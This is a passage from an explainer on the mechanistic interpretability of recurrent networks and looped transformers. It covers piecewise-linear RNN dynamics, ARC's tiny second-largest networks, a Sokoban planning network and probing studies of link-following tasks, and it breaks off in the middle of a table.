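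Fixed points now satisfy J_S h + c = 0, and SCYFI needs only this change to find them. Cycles are harder to find. For a cycle through r regions in a network with M units, the unknowns are the M − 1 coordinates of the point where the cycle crosses a chosen border and the time it spends in each of the r regions. The state must reach a border at the end of its time in each region and finally return to where it began, which gives as many equations as unknowns. A numerical solver can find the cycle, but it needs an initial guess at the sequence of regions.

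Brändle and colleagues compared the method with neural ODEs, continuous-time networks that advance the state in small numerical steps. On the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, their network with ten ReLU units did about as well as the best neural ODE and trained in 33 seconds, compared with 107. An ordinary PLRNN was slightly more accurate and trained in 5 seconds. The continuous version did much better than the ordinary PLRNN on irregularly sampled data. When trained on a random tenth of the observations from a simulated spiking neuron, the continuous version had a mismatch with the true distribution of states of 6.6, compared with 15.3 for the PLRNN, although one neural ODE scored 6.2.

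The most encouraging result for interpretation is that some of these networks need few borders. One network of 25 units reproduced the simulated neuron with ReLUs on only two units, which gives four regions, and its border crossings coincided with the spikes. Another network, with ReLUs on six units, learned the voltage of a real cortical neuron. It had both an attracting cycle, which corresponds to spiking, and an attracting fixed point, so the starting state can determine whether the model neuron keeps firing.

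### Networks without sharp borders

LSTMs and GRUs have no linear regions, because their gates are smooth. The second network that Smith and colleagues trained to choose where to linearize is part of a *Jacobian switching linear dynamical system*. This system has its own state a, which it updates in three steps:

1. The second network takes a(t) and returns a point e.
2. The original network's two Jacobians at e, J for the state and Jₓ for the input, become the current linear map.
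3. The next state is a(t+1) = e + J(a(t) − e) + Jₓ(x(t) − x*).

Here x* is a reference input, usually zero. The second network and the original one train together on a loss with four terms. Two terms are the task errors of the original network and the linear system. The third, |e − F(e)|², pushes e towards fixed points and slow points, and the fourth, |a − h|², keeps the linear system's state close to the original network's.

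Smith and colleagues tested the system on two artificial tasks. One resembled Sussillo and Barak's task of remembering three signs, and the other required the network to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. On both tasks, the system ran for a whole trial of 25 iterations with a smaller error than ordinary linearization made over a single iteration. The comparison was harder for the new system because its errors could accumulate, while ordinary linearization received the true state at each iteration.

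The third test used recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey reaching through a maze. The second network could produce a different linear map at every moment, but it produced practically the same one throughout every trial.

Training the two networks together can change the one being explained. In the memory task, the jointly trained network had eight marginally stable points, with two or three eigenvalues close to one, instead of the usual attractors and saddle points. This happened even when Smith and colleagues started from the weights of an ordinary trained network. The other two tasks showed no such dramatic change. Joint training may therefore make a network easier to explain, and we can't assume that the explanation applies to an existing model. The second network is also nonlinear, so the rule for switching between maps remains unexplained.

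### What one wrong crossing costs

A forecast can use the right matrix for every region and still fail because it gets one crossing wrong. The immediate error is often small. The maps on the two sides of a border agree at the border itself, so if we place unit i on the wrong side, the error in the next state is

wᵢ hᵢ

where wᵢ is the unit's column in W and hᵢ is its actual value. If the unit was barely on, we have lost very little so far. But the matrices of all the remaining iterations then multiply this error, and a slightly wrong state can lead to further wrong active sets.

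Consider a single number h that follows

h′ = 0.5h + 2 ReLU(h − 1) − 2 ReLU(h − 2)

This rule has three regions. Below 1 the next value is 0.5h, between 1 and 2 it is 2.5h − 2, and above 2 it is 0.5h + 2. The table shows how the values change from two starting points that differ by 0.03.

| Iteration | Start at 1.32 | Start at 1.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.320 | 1.350 |
| 1 | 1.300 | 1.375 |
| 2 | 1.250 | 1.438 |
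| 3 | 1.125 | 1.594 |
| 4 | 0.813 | 1.984 |
| 5 | 0.406 | 2.961 |
| 6 | 0.203 | 3.480 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 3.968 |

In the middle region, the difference between the two runs grows by a factor of 2.5 at every iteration. One run then leaves through the lower border and approaches 0, and the other leaves through the upper border and approaches 4. Each outer region halves any error at every iteration, so a forecast with the right exit becomes more accurate at later iterations. If the forecast has the wrong exit, its error approaches 4.

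Before the crossing, the outcome already depends on whether h starts above or below 4/3, the repelling fixed point of the middle region. To forecast the run, we have to know the state well enough to place it on the correct side of that point. If we get the side wrong, the error becomes permanent at the crossing. In larger networks, a mistake about the state may even lead us to predict the wrong kind of behaviour. Eisenmann and colleagues found a two-unit network with one attracting cycle of two states and another of three, so such a mistake could give the wrong period for every later iteration.

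### Six neurons that start a transition

In at least one trained network, a handful of units determine the important crossings between linear regions. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained ReLU networks to imitate hidden Markov models. Such a model jumps at random between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities for what the model emits. The networks received random noise as input and learned to produce sequences with the same statistics as the hidden Markov model's. The main analysis covers networks with 150 units.

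When Torre and colleagues switched off the noise, the network's state always went to the same fixed point, so the network did not have a separate attractor for each hidden state. Even a perfect search for attractors would have found only this point, which doesn't explain how the network switches. With the noise on, the state moved around a closed orbit, slowly in some places and quickly in others. Torre and colleagues divided the orbit into zones by the average number of iterations before the network's most likely output changes.

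| Zone | Iterations until the output changes | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Slow cluster | more than 8 | The state lingers, and small displacements shrink |
| Kick zone | 2 to 8 | Displacements grow in a few directions |
| Transition | fewer than 2 | The state moves almost directly to the next cluster |

One experiment tested where the noise matters by starting 30 runs from the same state, each with different noise. The runs spread out when that state was in a slow cluster, with some crossing the kick zone and others falling back, but they stayed close together when it was in a transition.

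In the network that imitated two hidden states, Torre and colleagues traced the transitions to two groups of three units, which they call *kick neurons*. Before the ReLU, their values are strongly negative in the clusters, close to zero in the kick zone and positive during transitions, so a little noise in the kick zone is enough to switch them on. The units in each group excite one another and inhibit the other group, and each group starts transitions in one direction. About 70 other units accumulate the noise over many iterations and push the kick neurons towards or away from their thresholds.

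Interventions support this account. The state stayed trapped in its cluster when Torre and colleagues silenced the kick neurons or cut off the noise to the units that accumulate it. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the state overshoot the next cluster. The network still switched normally when they manipulated units outside the circuit.

This network's 150 units allow up to 2^150 active sets, but six units largely determine when the network changes its output. The detailed account covers one small network, although Torre and colleagues found the same three zones in all their networks and similar circuits in other networks.

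We can predict how often transitions happen on average and where the state will go once it has crossed the kick zone. But even if we knew the whole circuit, we couldn't predict when the next transition will happen, because that depends on future noise. A forecast of the exact sequence would stop matching the actual one after the first transition it mistimed.

### Intervening for a few iterations at a time

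Torre and colleagues noticed the kick neurons because of their unusual activity, then altered them for entire runs of 60 iterations. Altering a unit for the whole run works less well if its role changes over time. Timing matters especially in a ReLU network, where silencing a unit that is already off has no effect.

*Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, addresses this by intervening on units only during short windows and by linearizing the network along its actual trajectory. The interventions identify the units that the task depends on, and the Jacobians from the linearization show how the strength of the connections between them changes over time.

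Two of the tests used artificial tasks with known answers. In a network that represents a position as a bump of activity on a ring, the method recovered separate circuits for stationary, traveling and jumping bumps. In a task of inferring the state of a hidden Markov model, the circuits the method selected did as well as the full network.

A third test used a memory task in which the context determines how the network should respond to its inputs. Each unit could either only excite or only inhibit others, as is roughly true of neurons in the brain. Recurrent excitation dominated the circuit that held the memory, while inhibitory units contributed when the memory had to switch. When the context changed, the memory circuit stayed the same and a separate gating circuit reorganised. Averaging over the whole run would have hidden this difference.

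*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, applies the same combination of methods to anatomically constrained networks trained on the Allen Institute's recordings of mice doing a visual task. It finds that units representing VIP cells, a type of inhibitory neuron, help process unexpected images, and that the timing of their activity matters. The circuit behind these recordings isn't known, so the result can't be checked against it, and the artificial tasks are better evidence that the method finds the right units.

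The Jacobians and the interventions can disagree near a border between linear regions. Silencing a unit is a large change that may switch other units on or off, which the Jacobians do not account for. When an intervention has a much larger effect than the Jacobians predict, a likely reason is that the state crossed into another region.

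## Has any recurrent network been explained from its weights through every iteration?

Yes, but the clearest example has ten parameters and runs for only two iterations. Larger networks have been only partially explained. Torre and colleagues found the kick neurons by looking at activity, whereas an explanation from the weights uses them to derive the state after each iteration for any input.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built MIPS, a system that automatically turns trained recurrent networks into Python code, and it solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. The same code covers every iteration, provided it does what the network does. In the two cases below, people analyzed the weights themselves. One group is seeking a complete account of tiny networks, and the other has a partial account of a much larger network that plans its moves in a puzzle game.

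### Ten parameters and six regions

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, released by the Alignment Research Center, a research group that works on the theory of AI alignment. The networks that ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and then output the position of the second-largest. Their update is

h(t+1) = ReLU(W h(t) + v x(t))

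The state starts at zero. After the last number, an output matrix turns the state into one score per position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. The numbers come from a standard normal distribution.

The smallest of these networks has two neurons and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is the smaller one. Rescaling the neurons makes the input weights v equal to +1 and −1 without changing what the network computes. The recurrent matrix W then has rows (−p, q) and (r, −s), where p and s are at most 1 and q and r are at least 1.

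We can now follow both iterations. If x₀ is positive, the first iteration stores it in the first neuron and leaves the second at zero. The second iteration sets the two neurons to ReLU(x₁ − p x₀) and ReLU(r x₀ − x₁). If x₀ is negative, its size goes into the second neuron instead, and the second iteration gives ReLU(x₁ − q x₀) and ReLU(s x₀ − x₁). Let D be the score of x₁'s position minus the score of x₀'s. The signs of the output weights make D equal to −A times the first neuron plus B times the second, with A and B both positive. This gives six linear regions:

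| x₀ | x₁ | Neurons on at the end | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | below p x₀ | second | B(r x₀ − x₁) |
| positive | between p x₀ and r x₀ | both | (Ap + Br)x₀ − (A + B)x₁ |
| positive | above r x₀ | first | A(p x₀ − x₁) |
| negative | below q x₀ | second | B(s x₀ − x₁) |
| negative | between q x₀ and s x₀ | both | (Aq + Bs)x₀ − (A + B)x₁ |
| negative | above s x₀ | first | A(q x₀ − x₁) |

D should be positive exactly when x₁ is the smaller number. In the four regions with one neuron on, D always has the right sign. In the first row, for example, r x₀ is at least as large as x₀, which is larger than x₁. Errors can occur only in the two regions with both neurons on, which contain the line x₀ = x₁. In those regions, the sign is always right only if the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ are equal, and in the trained network they agree to about 1 part in 2,048.

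The mismatch tilts the border between the two answers away from the line x₀ = x₁ by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two regions, or 1/2,048 in total. Every direction in the plane of x₀ and x₁ is equally likely, so the share of wrong answers is 1/2,048 divided by the 2π radians of a full circle, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured by running the network.

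The analysis also shows how to improve the network. If all the weights are 1 or −1, with the same signs as before, the second iteration gives exactly ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), and the network never makes a mistake.

### Two tests of an explanation

ARC requires an explanation of a network to produce a *mechanistic estimate*, which here means a figure for the network's accuracy deduced from its weights. A researcher at ARC describes the main rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Running the network on 100 inputs and reporting the average accuracy breaks this rule. Guessing 10 per cent because there are ten possible answers follows the rule, but the estimate is very crude, so ARC uses two tests of quality.

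The first compares the estimate's mean squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC made outperforming sampling its main goal for 2025. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, if it receives suitable advice about the network's structure. For the ten-parameter network, sampling needs about 13,000 runs on average to find one error, while the argument from regions takes a few operations.

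The second test, *surprise accounting*, counts the coincidences in an explanation in bits. Checking something that could equally well have gone either way costs one bit. ARC's count for the ten-parameter network has three parts:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each region with one neuron on
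- about 22 bits for the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions, at 11 bits each

The total is 40 bits. The 4 bits seem to be counted twice, because in those regions the ratio of the coefficients is one of the recurrent weights, but a total of 36 would lead to the same conclusion. Anything still surprising about the accuracy would add to the total, but almost nothing is left here. ARC calls an understanding full if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. It finds 40 bits of optimisation plausible, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. Nobody has independently measured how many bits went into the selection, so this verdict is partly a judgement.

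Both tests concern average accuracy over all inputs, whereas a forecast of later iterations concerns the state in a particular run. The formulas in the table give both the average accuracy and the state. For a larger network, someone could have good formulas for part of the state but no estimate of the accuracy, which is roughly the current situation for the largest of the three networks.

### From 32 parameters to 432

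The next network has four neurons, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. It has only 32 parameters, but already has too many regions for ARC to count checking each one separately as an explanation. ARC therefore used approximate symmetries in the weights to handle several regions together. This gave an estimate about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than with the smaller one. The analysis also led to a hand-built version that is 99.99 per cent accurate.

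The third network has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. As in the previous section, there could be up to 2^160 sequences of active sets, while the weights take up fewer than 14,000 bits even at 32 bits each. A list of regions could therefore take far more space than the weights themselves, so ARC looked for features instead.

Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14. After rescaling, their updates are approximately

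n₂ ← n₂ + n₄
n₄ ← ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

After every iteration, n₂ + n₄ equals the running maximum M, which is the largest number so far, or zero if no number has been positive. We can prove this by induction. At the start, n₂, n₄ and M are all zero. Suppose the sum equals M just before the network reads x. Then the new n₂ is M, and the new n₄ is ReLU(x − M), which equals max(x, M) − M because ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. These add up to max(x, M), which is the new running maximum.

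Three more neurons build on this pair, again approximately:

n₇ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)
n₆ ← ReLU(n₂ − x)
n₁ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

The same identity shows what they hold. Neuron 7 is the running maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 6 is the same except that the maximum leaves out the number just before the latest, and in neuron 1 it leaves out the one before that. Here are all five for the sequence 0.5, 1.2, −0.3, 0.9, 2.0:

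| Iteration | Input | n₂ | n₄ | n₂ + n₄ | n₇ | n₆ | n₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the third iteration, neuron 7 is 1.5 and neuron 6 is 0.8. Adding the latest input, −0.3, back to each gives a maximum of 1.2 with the previous number and 0.5 without it. The previous number was therefore the largest, and the second-largest is 0.5. One iteration later, neuron 1 has replaced neuron 6 as the neuron that leaves out the 1.2, much as remembered items change direction in the small recall networks described earlier. Comparing neurons 1 and 7 now gives a maximum of 0.9 without the 1.2 and 1.2 with it, so the second-largest number is 0.9.

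ARC extended the idea to a hand-built network with 22 neurons that forms all ten of these leave-one-out maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time. The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it can't be a copy of this design, and ARC has not matched most of the trained neurons to hand-built ones. Most of the 11 neurons outside the group are so densely connected that they can't be separated from the rest as neatly as neurons 2 and 4.

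The formulas are also approximate, and small errors can build up in a loop. If the two weights into neuron 2 were 0.98 instead of 1, a maximum of 1.2 from the first input would have shrunk to about 1.02 by the tenth number, and a tenth number of 1.1 would wrongly count as a new maximum. The error would carry over to neurons 6, 7 and 1, and neuron 1 would add the errors of three other approximate neurons. ARC has not worked out how large these errors become.

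ARC therefore has no adequate estimate of the 95.3 per cent accuracy, and has posed the problem as an open challenge. Sampling is hard to beat because one run of the network takes only about 2,900 multiplications. A thousand runs take about 3 million and typically give the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. A method could also come close to the true accuracy by luck on one network, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies.

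### Readers' attempts at the larger network

At least two readers of ARC's post have taken up the challenge in the comments. One of them studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and described what each receives from the previous state as

a(δ) · M + b(δ) · max(S, 0)

where M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is how many iterations ago M arrived. Each neuron has its own coefficients a and b. The formula accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variance (R² = 0.992), though closer to 95 per cent for some subsets. It agrees well with ARC's account, in which a leave-one-out maximum is M unless the number left out was the largest, in which case it is S. But the reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce these coefficients, and did not know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

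Martin Keane, the other reader, simplified the inputs by setting every number except the largest two to zero. The network was right on 100 per cent of these inputs. The set of active neurons was quite stable after one of these numbers arrived, so the iterations after both had arrived reduce to a single matrix for each pair of positions, found by multiplying one matrix per region as in the previous section. When the largest number came first, these matrices had spectral radii between 0.76 and 1.05, and three directions accounted for 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in the scores. When the second-largest came first, the spectral radii were between 1.37 and 2.91, and a single direction accounted for 87 to 93 per cent. The network seems to use two rather different mechanisms, depending on the order.

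This looks like progress on how the network stores positions, but it doesn't explain the network's errors. The network is perfect on the simplified inputs and wrong 4.7 per cent of the time on ordinary ones, so the errors must depend on the other eight numbers. An estimate based only on the largest two would predict perfect accuracy. Someone replying to Keane also asked for the correlations to be derived from the weights rather than observed. Keane found that removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy, so an account of only a few neurons is unlikely to be enough.

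By November 2026, ARC had not announced a solution. It has made more progress on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates the average, spread and other statistics of the activations layer by layer, which is more efficient than sampling for wide networks with random weights. These networks have no loop, and training gives weights a structure that the method does not account for. The ARC researcher quoted above admits that the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding such structure and using it to improve an estimate.

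### A network that plans in Sokoban

The second case is a less precise explanation of a much larger network, which plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes through a grid onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies this network, which learned the game by trial and error over 2 billion moves, without any built-in model of the rules.

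The network has three layers, each a version of the LSTM that works on a grid. It runs three iterations before each move, and each iteration passes through all three layers. The picture of the level stays the same during the three iterations, as in a looped transformer, and the network receives a new picture after the move. The state persists from move to move and has 96 channels, 32 per layer, each with one number for every square of the grid.

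Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel and found that 59 of them, which they call *path channels*, store planned moves. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it right. Other channels do the same for other directions and for the agent's own path. Short-term path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term ones cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over. Until then, the first push's short-term channel suppresses the second's.

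The network builds a plan by repeatedly applying *kernels*, small grids of weights that it uses in the same way at every square. Taufeeque and colleagues read the following steps from these weights:

1. Kernels that respond to the picture put the first positive values next to boxes and targets.
2. *Plan extension kernels* copy a value to the next square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Some continue in a straight line and others turn a corner. The straight ones are stronger, so a plan usually turns only when it can't go on.
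3. Negative contributions at targets, boxes and walls stop the plan from growing past them.
4. Where two short-term plans give different directions for the same square, each lowers the other, and the stronger one soon wins.

A kernel covers a 3×3 block of squares, so one application can move information by only one square. How far a plan extends therefore depends on how many times the network has applied its layers.

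### How the network abandons a bad plan

The same kernels can also remove a plan. They copy negative values as well as positive ones, so a negative value at one end of a path spreads towards the other end and cancels the positive values along the way.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this on a 20-by-20 level. A plan growing backwards from the target reached a junction where it could go straight or turn. It went straight because the straight kernels are stronger, then turned at a wall and continued until it hit a second wall. A strongly negative value appeared there and spread back along the path over the following iterations, weakening the plan at the junction. The other branch then became active and eventually met the plan growing forwards from the box.

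To test the mechanism, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at the second wall to be positive. The network then kept the bad path, planning to push the box through the wall. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels where a planned move had lost more than half its value in one step, just after a neighbouring square had gone negative. Forcing the negative value to be positive prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. They note that short-term channels also use negative values in the contest between directions. This may well explain the lower figure, but they did not separate out those cases, so about half the losses in short-term channels remain unexplained.

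### How strong is the other evidence?

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether path channels carry the plan from one move to the next. They erased the values that a group of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current picture. The table shows how much the share of solved levels fell.

| Channels without memory | Fall in solved levels |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
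| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The second row shows that the difference does not come from the number of channels. The other channels still matter somewhat, and 21 of them have no clear interpretation.

In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. Editing the channels that pass the next action to the output worked 99.7 per cent of the time, which is not very surprising because those channels come just before the decision. Editing the box-movement channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time, which is more informative because these channels hold the plan. Edits based on an earlier probe for box movements worked 82.5 per cent of the time. Editing the agent-movement channels worked only 53.2 per cent of the time, partly because they matter only when the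 agent is not pushing a box.

The labels fit the channels less closely than these results might suggest. When Taufeeque and colleagues predicted the channels' values from the picture and the future moves, the correlation was 0.66 for box-movement channels, 0.48 for channels that combine several directions, and 0.40 even for channels without a label. They regard these figures as lower limits, because a simple linear prediction can't represent rejected plans or plans still forming. Their account also mostly leaves out the LSTM's separate memory cell, although replacing its contents with average values at the start of every step reduced the share of solved levels by 21 per cent.

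The account did, however, predict behavior that would be hard to guess from ordinary play. The network normally prefers short paths, although nothing in the path channels seems to record a path's length. Taufeeque and colleagues reasoned that the network chooses short paths because they connect first. They set up a level with a 13-square path and a 7-square path, and started the network from a state in which both plans were two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path. When the longer plan had three squares to go and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The test used a single level, but the prediction was specific and could easily have failed.

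Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that its goal differs slightly from the training goal. Training deducted 0.1 points per move, so a shorter path was always worth more, but the network favours whichever plan connects first. They also found path channels and similar kernels in four other networks trained from different starting weights, so the mechanism is not peculiar to one training run.

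### What do the two accounts predict about later iterations?

The formulas for neurons 2 and 4 give their numerical values. If the weights were exactly 1 and −1, the induction would hold for any number of inputs, and these values could be calculated without running the network. A local linear approximation offers this kind of prediction only near a fixed point, but here the prediction remains valid across any number of switches between linear regions. However, the induction covers five of the 16 neurons and does not extend to the output.

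The Sokoban account extends to the network's output, but it mostly predicts only the direction of each change. From the current state, we can predict which squares a plan will spread to next, and that a negative value at a wall will weaken the path leading to it, but not by how much. We therefore can't tell which of two nearly equal plans the network will choose. Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes switches the network to a different plan for no apparent reason. We would expect this if each plan suppresses the other, because a tiny initial difference would then grow at every iteration, as it did for the starts at 1.32 and 1.35 in the previous section. The account also does not explain when the agent leaves one box to work on another.

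Their work on larger levels shows both how useful and how limited such predictions are. The network trained only on grids of 10 by 10, and on much larger ones it often fails because its plans fade as they get longer. If this diagnosis is right, stronger kernels should help. Multiplying the weights that update the state by 1.2 did let the network solve a 40 by 40 version of the level with the two walls, and zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 instead of 15 by 15. (The network's last layer fits only the original grid, so a probe had to read the moves from the state.)

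The right factor is harder to predict. Suppose a plan keeps 85 per cent of its strength with each further square, so that only 20 per cent is left after ten squares. A factor of 1.2 raises the 85 per cent to 102 per cent, so the plan no longer fades, but a factor of 1.4 raises it to 119 per cent, and values grow until the network's gates limit them. With a factor of 1.4 on the 40 by 40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop, the network could no longer backtrack, and the values on other squares changed chaotically from step to step. The paper's main text nevertheless gives 1.4 as the factor that stabilises longer paths. Taufeeque and colleagues found the limits by trying different values, because their account explains why a stronger kernel helps but not how strong it can be before the network stops abandoning bad plans.

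## What does each iteration of a looped transformer compute?

Taufeeque and colleagues had to find out how a Sokoban-playing network represents a plan before they could say what an iteration does to it. Some tasks are easier to study because we know every correct intermediate result in advance. If a model has to follow a chain of eight links, we know where each link leads, so we can look for those intermediate results in the state after each iteration.

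One hypothesis is that the repeated block contains a step of an algorithm, which the model carries out at every iteration. The other is that the loop uses fewer weights to imitate an ordinary deep network, whose layers do different things.

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained a one-layer model, run 12 times, to add up lists of three-digit numbers. On lists of 32 numbers it was right 99.6 per cent of the time, almost as often as a model with 12 different layers, while a single layer run once was never right. They also proved that a slightly larger loop can imitate an *untied* network, one whose layers each have their own weights, if that network has few distinct layers. In another proof, they showed that T iterations can reproduce T steps of written chain of thought. However, Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, point out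 that the chain-of-thought construction also adds token positions, attention heads and a wider state, so the result isn't due to looping alone.

A simple way to make the same weights act as different layers is to keep a counter c in the state. The update map F can then apply one function when c is 1 and another when c is 2, and add 1 to c at each iteration.

The proofs concern what a loop could compute, but training may produce something else. The hypotheses can be tested by measuring how much progress a trained loop makes at each iteration. If it repeats the same step, every iteration should advance the computation by the same amount, whereas a loop that imitates a deep network need not progress evenly.

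### Following a cycle for H hops

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inside the Loop* with a link-following task. The model reads, in random order, 16 links that join 16 numbered nodes into one cycle. It then gets a start node and a number of hops H, from 1 to 15, and has to name the node where the walk ends. Four hops from node 3, for example, might lead through 11, 6 and 2 to 9. Training never rewards the model for naming the nodes in between.

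The main comparison is between a four-layer block run eight times and an untied network. Both execute 32 layers, but the looped model has 3.2 million weights and the untied one has 25.7 million. The table shows how many of five training runs, each starting from different random weights, reached at least 80 per cent accuracy on every number of hops.

| Learning rate | Looped, 4 layers × 8 | Untied, 32 layers |
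|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The untied network can represent a solution, since it finds one at the middle rate. It also solved the task in two of five runs at the highest rate when Sesodia and colleagues added a training loss to three of its intermediate layers. The looped model's advantage is that it learns over a wider range of rates. This advantage may not come entirely from sharing weights, because the looped models, unlike the untied ones, also started with some weights at zero and received a learned signal for each iteration.

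A 16-layer block looped twice never solved the task at the highest rate, although it also executes 32 layers. Blocks of eight, four and two layers, looped 4, 8 and 16 times respectively, solved it in at least four of five runs.

### A staircase of intermediate nodes

To see how the models reach the answer, Sesodia and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that try to predict a given node from the state. For example, a probe for the second hop predicts which node comes second on the walk, using the state after a particular layer at the position just before the answer. They counted a node as decodable when the probe beat a control probe, trained on shuffled labels, by at least 50 percentage points.

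The next table shows the first layer at which each node became decodable on four-hop questions, in one run of each model with a learning rate of 0.0003.

| Model | First node | Second | Third | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, 4 layers × 8 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Untied, 32 layers | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |

In the looped model, roughly one new node becomes decodable per iteration of four layers. In the untied model, only the start node is decodable for 25 layers, and then all four nodes appear in quick succession. The untied model is probably still doing useful computation in those 25 layers. The probes read only one position, and the model may be combining links at other positions, for instance by computing where two hops lead from every node.

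The looped models receive a different signal at each iteration, which they could use as a counter. This signal seems mostly unnecessary, since without it three of four runs still solved the task, and the nodes still became decodable in the right order.

The number of hops the model makes per iteration depends on how many iterations are available. On eight-hop questions, the two-layer block with 16 iterations advanced about one hop per iteration in two of three runs and finished by the twelfth. The four-layer block with eight iterations took about two iterations for the first hop, later made two hops in a single iteration, and finished by the eighth. The eight-layer block has only four iterations, so it made several hops in one iteration and reached the answer during the fourth.

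These three models look much more alike when counted in layers, because they all use about 24 to 32 layer executions for the eight hops. The eight-layer block must contain at least two hops' worth of different layers, so it is something like a short deep network run four times rather than a single repeated hop.

*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the same dependence on the number of iterations in a different task. The models read a list of rearrangements of four objects and must give, at each position, the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. Over the iterations, the correct answers spread from the start of the list at a steady speed. For a list of n elements, they advanced by 0.51, 1, 2 and 4 elements per iteration in models trained with 2n, n, n/2 and n/4 iterations, each about the slowest speed that reaches the end of the list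 within the available iterations.

### Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The state may contain leftovers from earlier computation, or a quantity that is only correlated with the one the model uses, and a probe can decode either. For example, Sesodia and colleagues found that a probe could still decode a node fairly well for about two iterations after the walk had moved on from it. But when they stopped the loop early and applied the model's own output layer to the state, that layer never gave nodes the walk had already passed more than 10 per cent of the probability.

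Probes can also miss something the model has computed. One run of the two-layer block answered 99 per cent of eight-hop questions correctly even though hops 2 to 7 never became decodable. It may have used a different method, or stored those nodes in a form a linear probe can't read.

*Activation patching* tests directly whether the model uses information in its state. It copies part of the state from a run on one prompt (the donor) into a run on another (the receiver), then lets the remaining iterations finish. If the answer changes to match the copied state, the model must have used something in it. In the example above, the receiver starts at node 3 and should answer 9. A donor with the same cycle starts at node 0 and should answer 7. If the receiver answers 7 after the patch, the later iterations have continued the donor's walk.

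On six-hop questions, Sesodia and colleagues copied the donor's state at the position before the answer and at the answer's first digit. In two of the three runs they highlight, the model always gave the donor's answer when they patched after the second iteration or later. In the third run, it did so from the sixth iteration onwards.

This shows that the answer depends on the copied state, which a probe alone can't show. But the patch replaces everything at those two positions, including whatever the model stores about the start node, so it doesn't show that the model uses the direction the probe found.

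A harder test copies the state from a donor with the same start node but a different cycle. If the state holds only the current node, and each iteration looks up the next link in the prompt, the receiver should continue from the donor's current node along the receiver's own links. In four of five runs this answer was no more common than chance, and in the fifth it reached only 19 per cent. The copied state therefore seems to contain more than the current node. It may refer to positions in the donor's prompt, which hold different links in the receiver's prompt because the links are listed in random order.

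In their own task, Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one list position after a given iteration and recorded which later positions had wrong answers. The replacement did not affect positions the model had already solved, but it caused errors at those it had not. The boundary between the unaffected and affected positions moved along the list at the same speed as the correct answers. This is a stronger result than a successful probe because it shows when each position stops depending on the earlier ones.

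### The same weights, one hop or two

A model that averages one hop per iteration may not make one hop in every iteration. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained two-layer blocks on a similar task, with ten nodes and up to eight hops, and applied the output layer after every iteration. The table shows how far the most common answer to eight-hop questions moved in each iteration of four models. It starts at the second iteration because the starting point is ambiguous.

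| Model | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
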